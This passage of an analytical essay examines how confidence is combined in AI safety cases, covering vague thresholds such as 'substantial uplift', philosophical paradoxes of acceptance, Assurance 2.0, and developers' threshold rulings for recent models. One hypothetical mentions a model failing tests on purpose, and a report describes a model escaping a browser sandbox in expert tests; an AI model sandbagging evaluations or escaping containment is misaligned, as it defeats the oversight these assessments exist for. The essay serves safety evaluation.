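where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a cut-off of 2, the calculation in brackets gives 1.11, and Φ(1.11) is about 0.87, which matches the running example's confidence in premise 3. As a check on the fit, the curve gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all, and Hong and colleagues reported 85.5%.

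The probability ranges from 0.58 for a cut-off of 1.5 to 0.99 for a cut-off of 3. The average probability depends on how the assessor weights the cut-offs. It is 0.88 if all cut-offs from 1.5 to 3 get equal weight, and 0.81 if only 1.5, 2 and 3 are counted, with equal weight. If a lawyer expects the regulator to choose 1.5 with 60% probability, 2 with 30% and 3 with 10%, the average is 0.71.

The range of probabilities is sensitive to the lowest admissible cut-off, which is unclear. If 1.4 were admissible, the bottom of the range would drop from 0.58 to 0.50, because 1.4 is the middle of the estimate. Raising the highest cut-off from 3 to 3.5 would add less than 0.01 to the top of the range. Vagueness matters most when the cut-offs lie where the probability is concentrated. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices solved biology problems on a computer, found an uplift factor of 4.16. A curve fitted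 to their interval in the same way puts only 0.09 of the probability below 3 and almost none below 2. On those tasks, a claim that uplift was not substantial would probably be false at any admissible cut-off.

The cut-off also affects premise 5, that deployment poses no unacceptable risk without substantial uplift. With a cut-off of 3, premise 5 has to be true even of a model that helps almost 15 novices in 100 to succeed. The table uses invented confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.75 for premise 5. The last column multiplies each pair of figures by 0.97 for premise 1 and 0.90 for premise 2, assuming the premises are independent.

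| Cut-off for "substantial" | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Raising the cut-off makes premise 3 more likely to be true but premise 5 less likely, so the argument is strongest somewhere in the middle. If confidence in premise 5 falls steadily from 0.95 at a cut-off of 2 to 0.75 at a cut-off of 3, confidence in the whole argument peaks at about 0.73, at a cut-off near 2.2. An assessor who checked only the two ends of the range would miss this peak.

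The conclusion, that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, doesn't contain the word "substantial", and the regulator has already set the limit on harm. Each row is therefore a separate argument for the same conclusion. The developer can choose the cut-off that gives the strongest support, here 0.72, without claiming that it is the true meaning of "substantial". Averaging the last column and reporting 0.62 would be a mistake, because the weaker arguments don't reduce the support from the strongest one.

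The developer can't pick whichever cut-off is easiest to defend when the vague word is part of the conclusion. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards if a model can "significantly help" people to make certain weapons. A claim that a model falls short of that threshold is a claim about significant help, so an assessor still has to report a range, justify an average, or ask for a definition.

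### Changing the cut-off halfway

Now suppose that one team writes premise 3 and has a cut-off of 3 in mind, while another team writes premise 5 and has 1.5 in mind. Both use the phrase "substantial uplift". The first team is 0.99 confident in its premise and the second is 0.98 confident, so the argument appears to deserve

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.85

No single cut-off justifies this figure. For cut-offs from 1.5 to 2, confidence should be at most 0.87 in premise 3 and 0.98 in premise 5, which limits confidence in the whole argument to 0.74. For cut-offs from 2 to 3, the limits are 0.99 and 0.95 for the two premises and 0.82 for the whole argument. These limits assume only that confidence in premise 5 never rises as the cut-off rises. The extra confidence comes from ignoring the possibility of a rise by a factor between 1.5 and 3, which has a probability of 0.41 under the trial estimate.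 The first team counts such a rise as insubstantial, and the second team never considered whether it would be safe.

This equivocation is harder to spot than one that uses an ambiguous word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that no child should work, that every person is somebody's child, and therefore that nobody should work. Dictionaries list the two meanings of "child" separately. But "substantial" has the same dictionary meaning in both premises of the safety case, and both cut-offs are consistent with that meaning.

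Barrett and colleagues include this problem in a checklist for safety cases on cyber misuse. Under "Equivocation", they ask whether the developer has defined key terms and used them consistently. In their example, a developer notices that "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the upper claims of the argument than in the claims that support them.

Whether the shift makes the argument invalid depends on its direction. In the running example, the upper premise requires that success rise by less than a factor of 1.5, but the lower premise supports only the claim that it rises by less than a factor of 3. If the teams had swapped their cut-offs, the argument would still be valid, because anything below 1.5 is also below 3, but it would be weaker than necessary, at about 0.38.

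Averaging each premise separately can introduce a milder version of the error. An assessor who averages over the three cut-offs gets 0.81 for premise 3 and 0.89 for premise 5. Multiplying these by the figures for premises 1 and 2 gives 0.63, slightly more than the 0.62 from averaging the results of the three complete arguments. The first figure is higher because multiplying the averages partly pairs a high cut-off in one premise with a low one in the other. The difference is small here, but it always favours the developer when a higher cut-off strengthens one premise and weakens the other.

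Barrett and colleagues expect developers to make errors that favour their own systems, because they are trying to show that the systems are safe. They recommend appointing opponents to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the defence and prosecution lawyers are biased in opposite directions. Opponents would probably help with this error only if they read the whole case. A biologist who reviews premise 3 and a risk analyst who reviews premise 5 could each be thorough and still approve the argument. Asking for a number beside every use of "substantial" would expose the problem.

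### How likely is "likely"?

Diemert and colleagues heard doubts about numerical confidence from practitioners. An assessor who shares these doubts might instead write that a premise is "likely" or that confidence in it is "high". These words are also vague, and psychologists have measured how vague they are.

In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) showed people pairs of board-game spinners with different shares of the circle coloured in. People judged which of the two probabilities a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described better, and by how much. The researchers used these answers to draw a curve for each person and word, showing how well the word fitted each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The curves differed greatly between people but were stable for each person, so much of the disagreement came from real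 differences in what people meant by the words rather than from careless answers.

Publishing a definition doesn't remove these differences. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences from IPCC reports (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). People tended to read the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations matched the official meanings better when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

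In a safety case, the effect of small differences in interpretation grows with the number of premises. Suppose an assessor calls four independent premises "likely". A reader who takes the word to mean 0.90 should be 0.66 confident that all four are true, while a reader who takes it to mean 0.66 should be only 0.19 confident. The two readers could agree about every sentence in the case and still disagree about whether to release the model.

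### Calculating with words

Diemert and Weber (2025) designed Certus, a small programming language for safety cases, to let assessors express confidence in words and calculate with those words. The assessor writes a line such as "E1 is high" for each piece of evidence, and a rule for each claim that determines how confidence passes up to it. Each word stands for a *fuzzy set*, which a number can belong to fully, partly or not at all. Plotting how fully each number belongs gives the same kind of curve that Wallsten and colleagues drew, except that Diemert and Weber chose their curves instead of measuring them.

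The first version had seven words. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) uses nine and places them on a scale from −1, where the assessor rejects the claim as false, to 1, where the assessor is certain it is true.

| Word | Fits fully | Fits partly |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 only | – |
| Very high | 0.8 to 1 | down to 0.7 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.8 | down to 0.4 and up to 0.9 |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.5 | down to 0.1 and up to 0.6 |
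| Uncertain | −0.2 to 0.2 | down to −0.3 and up to 0.3 |
| Skeptical | −0.5 to −0.2 | down to −0.6 and up to −0.1 |
| Opposed | −0.8 to −0.5 | down to −0.9 and up to −0.4 |
| Very opposed | −1 to −0.8 | up to −0.7 |
| Reject | −1 only | – |

A value of 0.55, for example, belongs fully to "high" and half to "low". The values come from possibility theory and aren't probabilities. The theory measures separately how far the evidence supports a claim and how far it leaves the claim possible. Zero means the claim is entirely possible but has no support.

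Diemert demonstrates the method on a car's cruise control. One claim is that the system won't request braking or engine power while disengaged. Two other claims support it, one about a hardware interlock that blocks the signals and one about the software.

1. The assessor is "certain" of an analysis of how the interlock might fail. One analysis isn't enough to establish the claim about the interlock, so a rule limits that claim to "high".
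2. Confidence in an inspection of the source code is "very high". Inspection is weak evidence that software behaves correctly, so another rule limits the claim about the software to "low".
3. A built-in rule called FUSE combines the two claims. It converts the nine words to whole numbers from −4 to 4, so "high" becomes 2 and "low" becomes 1. Their average is 1.5, which FUSE rounds towards zero to 1, and the claim above them gets "low".

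A reviewer can read these rules and object to any of them, which is harder with the table of probabilities behind a Bayesian network. The assessor also doesn't have to justify choosing 0.87 over 0.86. But in the example, fuzzy sets with different curves in the same order would produce the same results, because FUSE uses only the whole numbers and the limits in the first two steps depend only on which word ranks higher. The calculation therefore doesn't show how the vagueness of "high" affects the conclusion.

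Diemert's main numerical claim for Certus is that confidence doesn't fall as an argument gains levels. He tested arguments with up to five levels, giving every piece of evidence the same strength. In the five-level argument, a Bayesian network with evidence at 0.9 gave the top claim 0.59. In Certus, evidence rated "very high" gave a top claim rated "very high", whether the rule for combining ratings took the lowest, the highest or the average. Diemert considers this an advantage because the result matches the strength of the evidence.

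That is a doubtful advantage in a safety case whose premises must all be true. The figure of 0.59 is 0.9 to the fifth power, which is the correct probability that five independent premises are all true when each has a probability of 0.9. Taking the lowest value is correct in possibility theory, but for probabilities it gives the upper Fréchet bound, which rests on the most favourable assumption about how the premises' failures overlap. An assessor might reasonably rate each of the four uncertain premises in the running example "very high". Certus's lowest-value rule would then rate the whole argument "very high", although the probability that all four premises are true is only 0.72 if they are independent. A hundred such premises would get the same rating. Assessors can write their own rules to lower the result as premises accumulate, but they would have to recognise the problem first.

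The words could also mislead people. Many readers would take "low belief" in a claim to mean that it is probably false. In Certus, "low" ranks above "uncertain" and means there is weak support for the claim. An executive might therefore draw the wrong conclusion from seeing "low" beside "the system is safe" or "attackers could get around the safeguards".

Diemert applied Certus to a safety case for a prototype medical device. He also compared it with 24 requirements, partly drawn from the interviews with practitioners. He judged that it fully met 19 of them, but met those on subjectivity, interpretation and ease of understanding only in principle, because they depend on how people use the language. He acknowledges that he hasn't run the user studies needed to test whether words reduce these problems. Such a study could give several assessors the same safety case and compare the words they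 choose and the probabilities they say they mean by them.

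## If every premise is certified, is the conclusion certified?

A reviewer can *certify* a premise in a safety case, which means accepting it as established despite some remaining doubt. Later steps can then use the premise without carrying along a confidence level, such as 0.87 or "high", which makes a long argument much easier to handle. This relies on *closure*, the principle that if a reviewer may accept each premise, they may also accept whatever the premises jointly entail.

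Suppose the reviewer in the running example certifies any premise that has a confidence of at least 0.85. If "substantial" again means at least a doubling of novices' success, premise 4 is true by definition. The other premises, at 0.97, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.95, all pass. By closure, the reviewer may then accept that deployment poses no unacceptable risk. But if the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 0.72, which is too low for the reviewer to certify even a single premise.

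### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the best-known objection to closure in 1959. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If a high probability is ever enough to justify accepting a claim, then this one is enough to justify accepting that ticket 1 will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. By closure, people are then justified in accepting that all the tickets will lose, although they know that one will win.

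In 1964 a graduate student, David Makinson, noticed something similar in the preface to a mathematics textbook. The author admitted that errors must remain in the book, though he presumably believed each statement in it. His beliefs couldn't all be true, yet he was reasonable to hold them.

*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) compares the lessons that Kyburg and Makinson drew. Kyburg concluded that closure fails for claims that are merely probable, and jokingly called the insistence on it everywhere "conjunctivitis". Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that contradict each other. The two conclusions are compatible. The paradoxes are harder to dismiss together because the problem arises both without numbers, in the preface, and with exact probabilities, in the lottery, so neither a quirk of probability theory nor the vagueness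 of everyday language explains it.

The preface paradox resembles the sorites, since both lead from many convincing statements to an unacceptable conclusion. But Keefe points out that the book's author believes each statement without believing that they are all true, whereas people who find the sorites compelling believe both every conditional and the general rule. This difference can help to identify a reviewer's problem. A reviewer who approves every premise but doubts that they are all true is uncertain about the facts, while one who can't believe that a single extra success would ever make uplift "substantial" is dealing with vagueness.

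### Three rules that conflict

Both paradoxes show that nobody can always follow these three attractive rules:

- *Threshold:* accept any claim that is probable enough.
- *Closure:* accept whatever follows from the claims already accepted.
- *Consistency:* never accept a contradiction.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the conflict, because for any threshold below certainty there is a lottery large enough to cause the same trouble.

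If a reviewer certifies twenty independent premises at 95% each, the probability that they are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one is probably false. With 59 such premises, the probability that at least one is false passes 95%. The threshold rule would then require the reviewer to certify that at least one of their certified premises is false, which puts them in the position of the author in the preface paradox. The six published cases Diemert and Weber examined averaged roughly 350 claims and pieces of evidence.

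### Ways out, and what they cost

Kyburg responded by giving up closure. A reviewer could still reason from any one accepted claim, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. But the reviewer couldn't automatically combine two accepted claims, and a safety case needs all its premises together to reach its conclusion.

Makinson suggests keeping closure as a "lossy" rule, which loses a little confidence each time it is used, as compressing a photograph loses a little detail. Adams's theorem guarantees that the doubt about a combined claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts about its parts. The loss is tolerable if the claims start well above the threshold and people don't combine too many. This is sensible advice, but it requires the reviewer to keep track of the doubts again, which certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

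Some computer scientists treat an accepted claim as certain until they find a reason to withdraw it. Makinson, who used to work this way, calls the approach "quick and dirty". It suits people who have no time to calculate probabilities or no meaningful ones to use. But the lottery paradox returns if people can combine accepted claims without limit, so somebody still has to say when to stop.

Another option is to replace the fixed threshold with one that rises with the number of premises. For twenty independent premises to be 95% likely to be true together, each needs a confidence of about 99.7%. The reviewer of one premise then can't judge whether it is good enough without knowing about the other nineteen. If the developer splits a premise in two, the standard rises for all of them. The extreme version is to accept only what is certain, but Kyburg objected that this would leave people with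 almost no beliefs about the world.

It's also possible to live with the contradiction. Makinson considers how the textbook writer could avoid it. The writer could withdraw the admission of error, but this would be overconfident. He could delete statements until he was sure that no errors remained, but this would leave a very short book. Or he could keep rechecking everything until the work became unbearable. The developer of a safety case has even less choice, because deleting a premise that the argument needs makes the argument invalid. Makinson would tolerate an inconsistency that takes a large number of claims to produce and a lot of effort to remove. He concedes that "large" has no natural cut-off and compares the problem to the ancient puzzle about how many hairs a bald man can have.

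### Accepting only what is stable

A single new fact can also reduce the probability of a well-supported claim to zero. Combining two claims that are each more than 50% probable can't do this. For example, premise 2 might have a confidence of 0.90 given the developer's test report, but zero given that report and a log showing that the model failed tests on purpose.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb makes resistance to new evidence part of the standard for belief. In his *stability theory*, a claim is stable if its probability stays above a set level, which must be at least 1/2, given any evidence that doesn't rule the claim out. (The slides *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* give the formal definition.) "Ticket 1 will lose" isn't stable, because its probability would drop from 0.999999 to 0.5 if people learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

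Leitgeb's theory preserves closure because a person accepts one stable claim and everything it entails. All the accepted claims together are then at least as probable as that stable claim, which must have a probability above 1/2. A reviewer therefore couldn't accept all twenty premises certified at 95%, because their joint probability is only 0.36.

In the running example, whether the claim is stable depends on how the assessor divides the possibilities. If the only possibilities are that all the premises are true (0.72) or that at least one is false (0.28), the claim is stable, because no compatible evidence can reduce the 0.72. But if the assessor divides the 0.72 into 0.45 for cases where the model raises novices' success by less than a factor of 1.2, and 0.27 for cases where the factor is between 1.2 and 2, the claim isn't stable. Evidence that eliminated only the 0.45 would leave 0.27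 against 0.28, and the probability that all the premises are true would fall to 0.49.

Whether the reviewer may accept the premises therefore depends on how finely the reviewer divides the possibilities, and a careful reviewer who draws more distinctions can accept less. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

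### Accepting a claim for a purpose

People could instead accept a claim only for the purpose of a particular decision. Makinson gives the example of someone whose friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets. If that person refused to believe that the tickets will lose because nobody can be certain, they would give up a good reason to say something to the friend. But the same person shouldn't rely on "every ticket will lose" when advising the organisers whether to set aside money for the prize.

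In the running example, a reviewer might accept premise 3 for deciding which tests to run next but not for deciding whether to release the model. This avoids the paradox because nobody accepts a claim for all purposes. The drawback is that another team that wants to reuse a certified premise in a case about a different release has to check whether the premise is good enough for that decision too.

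### The same problem in court

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that each element of a claim is more likely than not. Suppose someone sues a driver and must prove both that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If the two elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, each meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem famous in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

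Cohen concluded that legal proof doesn't use ordinary probability. He proposed grading a claim by the kinds of relevant challenge it has survived, and on his scale two claims together are as well supported as the weaker one. The element-by-element rule is valid on this scale. But the scale has the same weakness as the lowest-value rule in Certus, because it can give a claim with a hundred elements the same grade as a claim with one.

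A more modest reply is that the elements are rarely independent. Evidence that the driver was speeding supports both carelessness and causation, so the probability of both may be nearer 0.7 than 0.49. Such overlap often raises the joint probability, but it isn't guaranteed to. Jurors could also apply the standard to the claim as a whole, but claims with more elements would then be harder to win. To reach 0.5 overall, two independent elements would need about 0.71 each, and five would need about 0.87 each.

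Other scholars, including Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, think jurors should compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one. In Edward Cheng's probabilistic version, jurors compare the claimant's account with each rival account separately. The claimant's account, that the driver was careless and caused the injury, has a probability of 0.49. The probability is 0.21 that he was careless but didn't cause it, 0.21 that he caused it without being careless, and 0.09 that he did neither. The claimant wins because each rival account is less probable.

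Comparison suits a civil court, which has to find for one side and treats mistakes against either side as about equally bad. It suits a safety case less well, because a regulator wants to know the total chance that something is wrong with the argument, here 0.51, regardless of how it is spread over the three different stories.

### How Assurance 2.0 certifies a premise

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, recommends treating a claim as a "settled fact" once the evidence for it passes some threshold. The rest of the case is then ordinary logic. The simplest option he considers is to count the top claim as true when every claim based directly on evidence has passed. On its own, that option would be the threshold rule followed by closure.

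But Rushby also requires the argument to be *indefeasible*, meaning that the developer has considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the conclusion. He explains this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that says two o'clock and believes it. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she never considered that the clock might be broken. If this were a safety case, a reviewer would ask her for evidence that the clock was working.

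Assurance 2.0, the method Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, builds on this standard. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes roughly the following assessment.

1. Software checks the structure. Every branch of the argument must lead to a single top claim and end in evidence, a stated assumption or a doubt that the developer has openly accepted.
2. People judge whether each claim really follows from the claims below it, and whether the evidence is strong enough. Evidence counts as strong if it makes the claim much more probable than before. Otherwise a reviewer who already believed the claim might give credit to worthless evidence.
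3. Developers and reviewers look for defeaters. A defeater that somebody has confirmed, or that nobody has investigated yet, makes the claim it challenges "unsupported". If they refute the defeater, the claim recovers, and they can keep the defeater on record for later reviewers.
4. The developer shows that any remaining doubts are too small to matter.
5. Only then may the assessor calculate probabilities, mainly to compare arguments or decide where more work would help.

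In the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby require separate support for each part of a compound claim, because evidence can support the whole claim without supporting every part. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the probability that it is red stays at 1 in 2. Similarly, a low test score might seem to support "the model scored badly and can't help novices", but it supports only the first half.

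The doubts that remain in the fourth step are defeaters the developer can't or won't eliminate. For each one, the developer multiplies the chance of having misjudged it by the worst possible consequences and compares the result with a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four categories.

| Category | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt is above the threshold by itself | No |
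| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the whole group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and total severity are below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many doubts of the same kind are below the threshold even together | Yes |

Software tools sometimes leave questions about a program for people to settle by hand, and people make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby say of such minor doubts that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

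### Does this escape the paradox?

Assurance 2.0 avoids the simplest form of the lottery paradox. A reviewer wouldn't certify "ticket 1 will lose", because the result of the draw is credible new information that could overturn it. The reviewer probably wouldn't certify premise 3 of the running example either, because a trial with novices could easily overturn it and a doubt of 0.13 about a serious harm is hard to call minor. In effect, Bloomfield and Rushby replace the threshold rule with a much stricter one that, like Leitgeb's, excludes claims that are probable but fragile.

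They still rely on closure, however. They describe the premises as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and infer that the conclusion is reasonable or plausible too. The lottery example shows that this doesn't follow if "plausible" only means "very probable". It follows only if the remaining doubts are small enough when combined, so the inference depends mostly on the requirement to assess them together.

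If a developer reduces the doubt about each of 100 independent premises to 0.001, each doubt looks negligible, but the probability that at least one premise is false is nearly 10%. To judge whether the doubts are acceptable as a group, the reviewer has to estimate how large they are, how they are related and what they could lead to, but this calculation was supposed to come after that judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers put figures on residual doubts to explore their effect, but also say that assessors can ignore doubts that are truly residual.

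The word "negligible" then brings back the sorites. If ten minor doubts are acceptable and 100 aren't, one more doubt should make the difference at some point, but no particular doubt seems large enough to do so. A developer can avoid this by setting a numerical threshold for concern, but then has to justify the number. "Credible" is also vague, since someone has to decide which imaginable discoveries are too far-fetched to consider.

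The method therefore avoids the contradiction but leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as "negligible" and "credible". This still improves on a bare threshold, because the developer has to list the doubts and defend them as a group. But the list can't include doubts nobody thought of, and reviewers know from experience that some of their past judgements were wrong.

Rushby's account of aircraft certification shows how an industry can manage this problem. Suppose that regulators are 90% confident that each aircraft type they certify is free of critical faults. If they certify ten types, they should expect one of them to have a fault, even though they stand by each certificate. Rushby's answer is that there are other protections besides the certificate. Flight tests add some evidence, and at first regulators need confidence only in the first few months of operation by a small fleet.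 Each period without failures then supports confidence in the next, when the fleet is larger. An AI developer could release a model in stages for the same reason. This would help only if the model stayed in use long enough to build up a record, and if its failures were noticeable and not catastrophic.

### Who certifies the whole?

Rushby recommends assessing one claim or one step at a time, because nobody can take in a large case at once. Reviewers must also check that a claim means the same in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it, which would catch a shift in the meaning of "substantial". Assurance 2.0 divides the work further by letting specialists develop and approve standard parts of an argument in advance. The reviewers of a particular case then check that each part applies, without reassessing it from scratch.

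This division of labour is efficient, but every part can pass without anybody judging the whole. If a different specialist certifies each of the four uncertain premises in the running example at the 0.85 threshold, all four can follow the rule correctly without seeing the combined figure of 0.72.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an evaluation end with a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators explain how they understand the system, what they think of the case as a whole and whether to deploy. They don't expect the evaluators to check every detail. In the running example, though, the evaluators would have to explain why doubts of 0.03, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.05 are acceptable together, which they can't do by signing off on each premise separately.

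## What should be decided when a threshold may have been crossed?

Evaluators who judge a safety case as a whole sometimes have to decide before they have settled every doubt. Test results may conflict, or the threshold may be worded too vaguely to tell whether the model has crossed it. The decision then depends on the *burden of proof*, meaning which side has to justify its position and loses if it can't.

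A policy could require stronger safeguards unless the developer shows that a model is below the threshold, or require them only if somebody shows that it is above. In the running example, people could draw the line for "substantial" uplift anywhere from a factor of 1.5 to 3. Under both policies, a model that raises novices' success by a factor of 4 needs the safeguards and one that raises it by a factor of 1.2 does not. At a factor of 1.8, the first policy requires them and the second does not. The policies would also differ if the cut-off were exact but a trial's interval for the uplift included values on both sides of it. A burden of proof therefore produces a decision whether the problem is vagueness or uncertainty.

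### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires ASL-3. Its policy at the time required the higher standard both for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic therefore had to justify using the lower standard. It had done so for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while warning that later models might need more.

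The announcement cites the pace of progress and the chance to practise the protections before they became necessary as reasons for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) likewise says that the company prepared the protections because it expected upcoming models to carry "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". Acting early also caused fairly little disruption, because the new filters targeted long, weapons-related workflows and did not block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

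A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference can matter because a commitment that takes effect when a model "reaches" a threshold may not bind a developer that only acts as if the model had reached it. The commenter wondered whether this meant Anthropic had technically kept its original commitment.

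Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. That plan suits uncertainty about facts, which more tests can reduce. But a year later Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a newer model crossed its threshold for known weapons. Part of the difficulty may be the phrase "significantly help", which no test can define. If so, a provisional precaution could last until somebody rewrites the threshold.

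### Mythos 5: near the border, judged below it

The newer model came out in June 2026 as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both products assesses the model against two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, with a different burden of proof for each.

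For CB-1, Anthropic classified the model as over the threshold by default, "without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it weighed the evidence on both sides and concluded that the model was "near the border" but had not crossed it. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with the CB-2 ruling because the CB-2 threshold is based on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up teams that already have experts, and make them more likely to succeed, without replacing most kinds of world-class expertise. The ruling therefore depends heavily on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had last revised in May 2026, a month before the ruling. The same finding would have made it harder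 to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the March 2025 threshold, which was based on whether a model could "substantially uplift" state weapons programmes.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

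Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and they might sometimes do so even if specialists kept a modest advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic cited the model's weak ideas and poor judgement as evidence against this. The model rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans containing flaws it had already detected. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

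Anthropic added that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. It listed this gap in the evidence alongside the model's weaknesses, but the gap doesn't show whether the model is weak. If Anthropic had been required to prove that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, the gap would have counted against the ruling. Outside evaluators supplied some of the evidence, but Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

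Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold. New filters pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and only vetted users can access Fable 5's full biological abilities. Anthropic called the remaining risk from novel weapons low, but higher than for any previous model and with "significant uncertainty".

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

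With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, doubt about whether the model had crossed a threshold counted against the developer, as it had with Opus 4. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

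On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met it. By then, Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown ones during that test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

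A model meets the formal definition of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. A developer that wanted to avoid this classification could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI read "many" against its own commercial interest, whereas Anthropic's reading of "functionally substitute" allowed it to avoid a higher classification.

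The ruling still allowed a release. OpenAI's framework permits one if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. Its evidence included a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse. The burden of proof was still on OpenAI, but OpenAI also decided whether it had met that burden, and the decision now depended on the disputed meaning of "sufficiently" instead of "many".

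### Rulings since September

Anthropic has kept placing its models below CB-2. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgment, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. Over a chain of such comparisons, modest differences could add up, taking models from near the threshold to well past it.

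In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that without the model, people would have needed 15 working days to match the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither figure has a published cut-off. The 15 days also can't be compared with the 40 to 95 days for Mythos 5, because the teams worked on a different problem.

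Google has faced borderline results too. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model's safety summary could not rule out that several of Google's thresholds had been crossed.

### How doubt about an argument limits the risk it can support

A ruling such as "below CB-2" may be wrong, and the chance of error puts a floor under the risk that a developer can claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) make this point in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about very unlikely catastrophes. The overall risk is

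P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that the risk is one in a million if the argument is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong, and that the chance of error is 1%. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00001099

or about 11 in a million. Roughly ten of the 11 come from the possibility of error. Refining the argument until it gives a risk of one in a billion would reduce the total only to 10 in a million.

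| Chance that the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
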